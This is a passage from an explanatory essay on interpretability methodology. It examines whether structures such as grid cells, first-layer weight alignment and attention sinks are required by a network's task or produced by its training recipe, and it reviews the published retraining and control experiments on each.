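Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several earlier papers described the target as a difference of Gaussians with equal peaks, while the papers' code used a difference of softmaxes. On a two-dimensional floor, a bump that is twice as wide and equally high has four times the total, so the constant component dominates again. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids.

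But having the right waves in the target isn't always enough. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians within the range where the theory predicts lattices. Only one had better grid scores than the networks trained on the difference of softmaxes, and two reruns of its recipe with other seeds did not.

#### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, responded that these results agree with their theory, because grids appear "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to appear when it predicts they should not. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory is about the targets, not path integration specifically. They pointed out that Sorscher's group had itself obtained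 grids in autoencoders, which reproduce the target without receiving any velocities.

The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive the grids are to the target width. On the first author's website, Schaeffer and colleagues state that changing the width from 12 centimetres to 11 or 13 eliminates the grids. Sorscher's group reported grids throughout that range, using networks with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer's group repeated its sweep from 8 to 20 centimetres with 4,096 units, the grids again depended heavily on the width. Both results could be right if grids form over a range of target widths spanning a few centimetres, but then the statement on the website is too strong for the larger networks.

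Researchers also disagreed about Gaussian targets, which are easier to defend as a model of place cells. Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complex network with a dropout rate of 0.5. They also found that reducing the dropout or learning rate, or changing the optimizer, removed the lattices without harming position tracking. In their simpler networks, Gaussian targets gave lower grid scores than random noise smoothed and cut off at zero. Sorscher's group had earlier made the same criticism of Banino's hexagonal patterns, finding them no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

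Much of the dispute is about whether the target encoding is part of the task or part of the recipe. If the task is to determine position, the encoding is part of the recipe, because coordinates report a position as well as bumps do. In that case, the results from the 8,900 networks refute the strong claim. If the task is to drive output cells with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, the encoding is part of the task, and grids are much closer to being required. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) mentions this kind of output in its short summary, but one of its highlights states only that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. Without the condition on the output, that claim is false, but it is still repeated, for example in the introduction to *A simple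 model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*.

The agreement between the early studies was also less independent than it looked. The researchers all knew what a grid cell looks like before training began, and Schaeffer's group argues that they adjusted losses, targets and regularizers until the result resembled one. Kenneth Harris of University College London, who took no part in the study, told the McGovern Institute that networks have so many parameters that "getting them to replicate an existing result is not as surprising" as a successful prediction. If researchers adjust a training setup until the structure appears and only then publish, even ten published successes are very weak evidence about the setups they discarded.

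#### What path integration contributes

Path integration does seem to explain why grid cells in the same module share an orientation. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed the debate and compared models that only encode position with models that also update it from movement. The position-only models can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices have different orientations, typically falling into two groups 30° apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module.

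The alignment makes sense because it simplifies updating. Suppose a cell fires at many places and the animal takes one step north from one of them. If every other cell in the module has the same lattice, shifted, then the same second cell should fire next whichever of those places the animal started from. With lattices at different angles, the next cell depends on the starting place, so the network has to learn many separate rules. But aligned lattices are worse for encoding position alone, because any two places that produce the same response in one cell also do so in the rest of the module.

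Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if they must path integrate and encode position under biological constraints, mainly low and nonnegative firing rates. They add that nobody yet knows exactly which constraints are necessary. Their conclusion is weaker than the 2018 claims and fits the evidence better, but "robustly" is too strong because many of the successful models also need a special target or an extra loss that favours a particular spacing.

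Even when grid cells appear, the network may not use them. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* describes a network that learned to path integrate in three simulated environments and developed hexagonal units. Dorrell and Whittington report that networks like this track position with other units, which respond in parallel bands across the floor, and can path integrate without their grid cells. A structure can therefore return in every retrained network as a by-product, so researchers still have to ablate it to find out whether the network uses it.

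A harder task might need grid cells even though simple tracking does not, as Cao and Yamins's argument would suggest. Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reports that all the networks in Banino's maze experiments learned to reach a goal, but only those with grid cells took a shortcut when a barrier was removed. The experiments lack a comparison network that has no grids but tracks position equally well and is otherwise the same. Lowering the dropout might produce one, since it can remove lattices without harming position tracking. If that network also took the shortcut, the harder task would not require grids either.

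A further difficulty, identified by a peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, is that if a model leaves open both the purpose of grid cells and the brain's constraints, we can make it fit by adjusting either one. A model can test the purpose if we know the constraints, or help identify the constraints if we know the purpose.

### Keeping the recipe and changing the task

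The autoencoders without velocities illustrate the complementary experiment, which keeps the recipe and changes or removes the task. If the structure still appears, the original task wasn't needed to produce it. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports another case, in which a network that navigates using images alone developed grids, although it has no memory and so can't add up past movements. The grids were hexagonal only with a low learning rate and strict limits on gradient size, and higher learning rates produced square ones. The network's outputs imitated place cells, so the target may again be the common cause.

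This test addresses what produces a structure, so it can't refute the claim that the task requires that structure. For example, the attention weights in every softmax head sum to one, whatever the task. Every task therefore "requires" this property within the class of softmax transformers, even though no task produces it.

#### Random labels and random weights

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) removed most of an image-classification task by giving each training image a randomly chosen class. A large network can memorize such labels but can't learn from them what cats or ships look like. The weights in the first layer still lined up with the *principal components* of the images, the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. The researchers proved that this happens in an idealized case with normally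 distributed inputs. Networks trained first on random labels often learned the real labels faster.

Networks trained on random labels also develop this alignment, so the images and the training procedure are enough to produce it. Finding it in a hundred ordinary image classifiers would therefore not show that recognizing objects requires it. To separate the effect of the images from that of the training procedure, one would have to change the images as well, for example by replacing them with noise that has different principal components.

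A stricter control leaves out training altogether. In 2019, Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported units that respond to a particular number of dots in a network trained to classify photographs. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in a network with random weights, so training on photographs was not needed to produce them. Liang and colleagues tried this control for massive activations in one case, an untrained Qwen, and it did not produce them, so in that case the activations depended on training.

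Untrained networks are also a check on the measure. Some units in any large network will pass a grid-score or correlation threshold, so the number that pass with random weights is the baseline for a trained network. Schaeffer's smoothed noise served the same purpose.

#### Attention sinks without short contexts

Sun and colleagues changed a language model's task more selectively. Training on next-token prediction normally counts the error at every position in a text, including the first few, where the model has little context. They changed only the range of positions that count towards the loss, keeping the architecture and the rest of the training setup the same.

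| Positions counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the first 1,023 positions lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 13.0% without changing the perplexity. Positions 1,024 to 5,120 give the model about as many predictions per text as the baseline, and the sink ratio was still only 8.0%, so the fall doesn't come from having fewer predictions. Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, but all four models without short contexts had far lower sink ratios than all three with them.

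They conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. They argue that a head that needs only nearby words can use the first token to reduce the influence of distant ones, and that this matters less when every prediction has a long context.

The heads in the restricted models might form no sink at position 50 but a strong one at position 3,000. The measurement would have missed this, because Sun and colleagues calculated every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. In the restricted models, none of those positions ever counted towards the loss, so training shaped attention there only indirectly, through later tokens that used the early hidden states. The enormous activations are a reason to suspect that sinks form later, since they usually occur with sinks in the standard design. Measuring both models at positions 1,024 to 4,096 would settle the question without any new training.

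### Combining the two tests

The table applies only if performance held when the recipe changed and the networks learned the changed task properly. A network that learns nothing will lack most structures for that reason alone.

| | Structure stays when the task changes | Structure goes when the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure stays when the recipe changes** | Something common to all the networks produces it, such as the data, an untested part of the recipe or the measure itself. | The task probably calls for it, at least within the range of recipes tried. This is the best support that retraining can give to a claim of requirement. |
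| **Structure goes when the recipe changes** | The task does not require it, and the original recipe produces it on other tasks too. | The task does not require it, but the original recipe produces it in response to something in the task. |

The alignment of first-layer weights with the images belongs in the top left. Hexagonal maps disappear with other target encodings but remain without path integration, so they belong in the bottom left if the target encoding counts as part of the recipe. Unlike the maps, the alignment of the lattices within a module disappears without path integration.

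Attention sinks in language models belong in the bottom right if the context-length result holds at later positions. Adding a gate removes most of them without hurting performance, and so does training with a loss that excludes short contexts. We would expect both results if the sinks are a workaround.

The top-right cell is the hardest to fill, because a single new recipe can move a structure out of it. Sinks would have been in that cell after Sun and colleagues' first fifteen recipes and the change in context length. The sink in Ran-Milo's one-layer softmax networks stays there, because the proof covers every recipe and a sink is no longer necessary if the task is to output an average everywhere.
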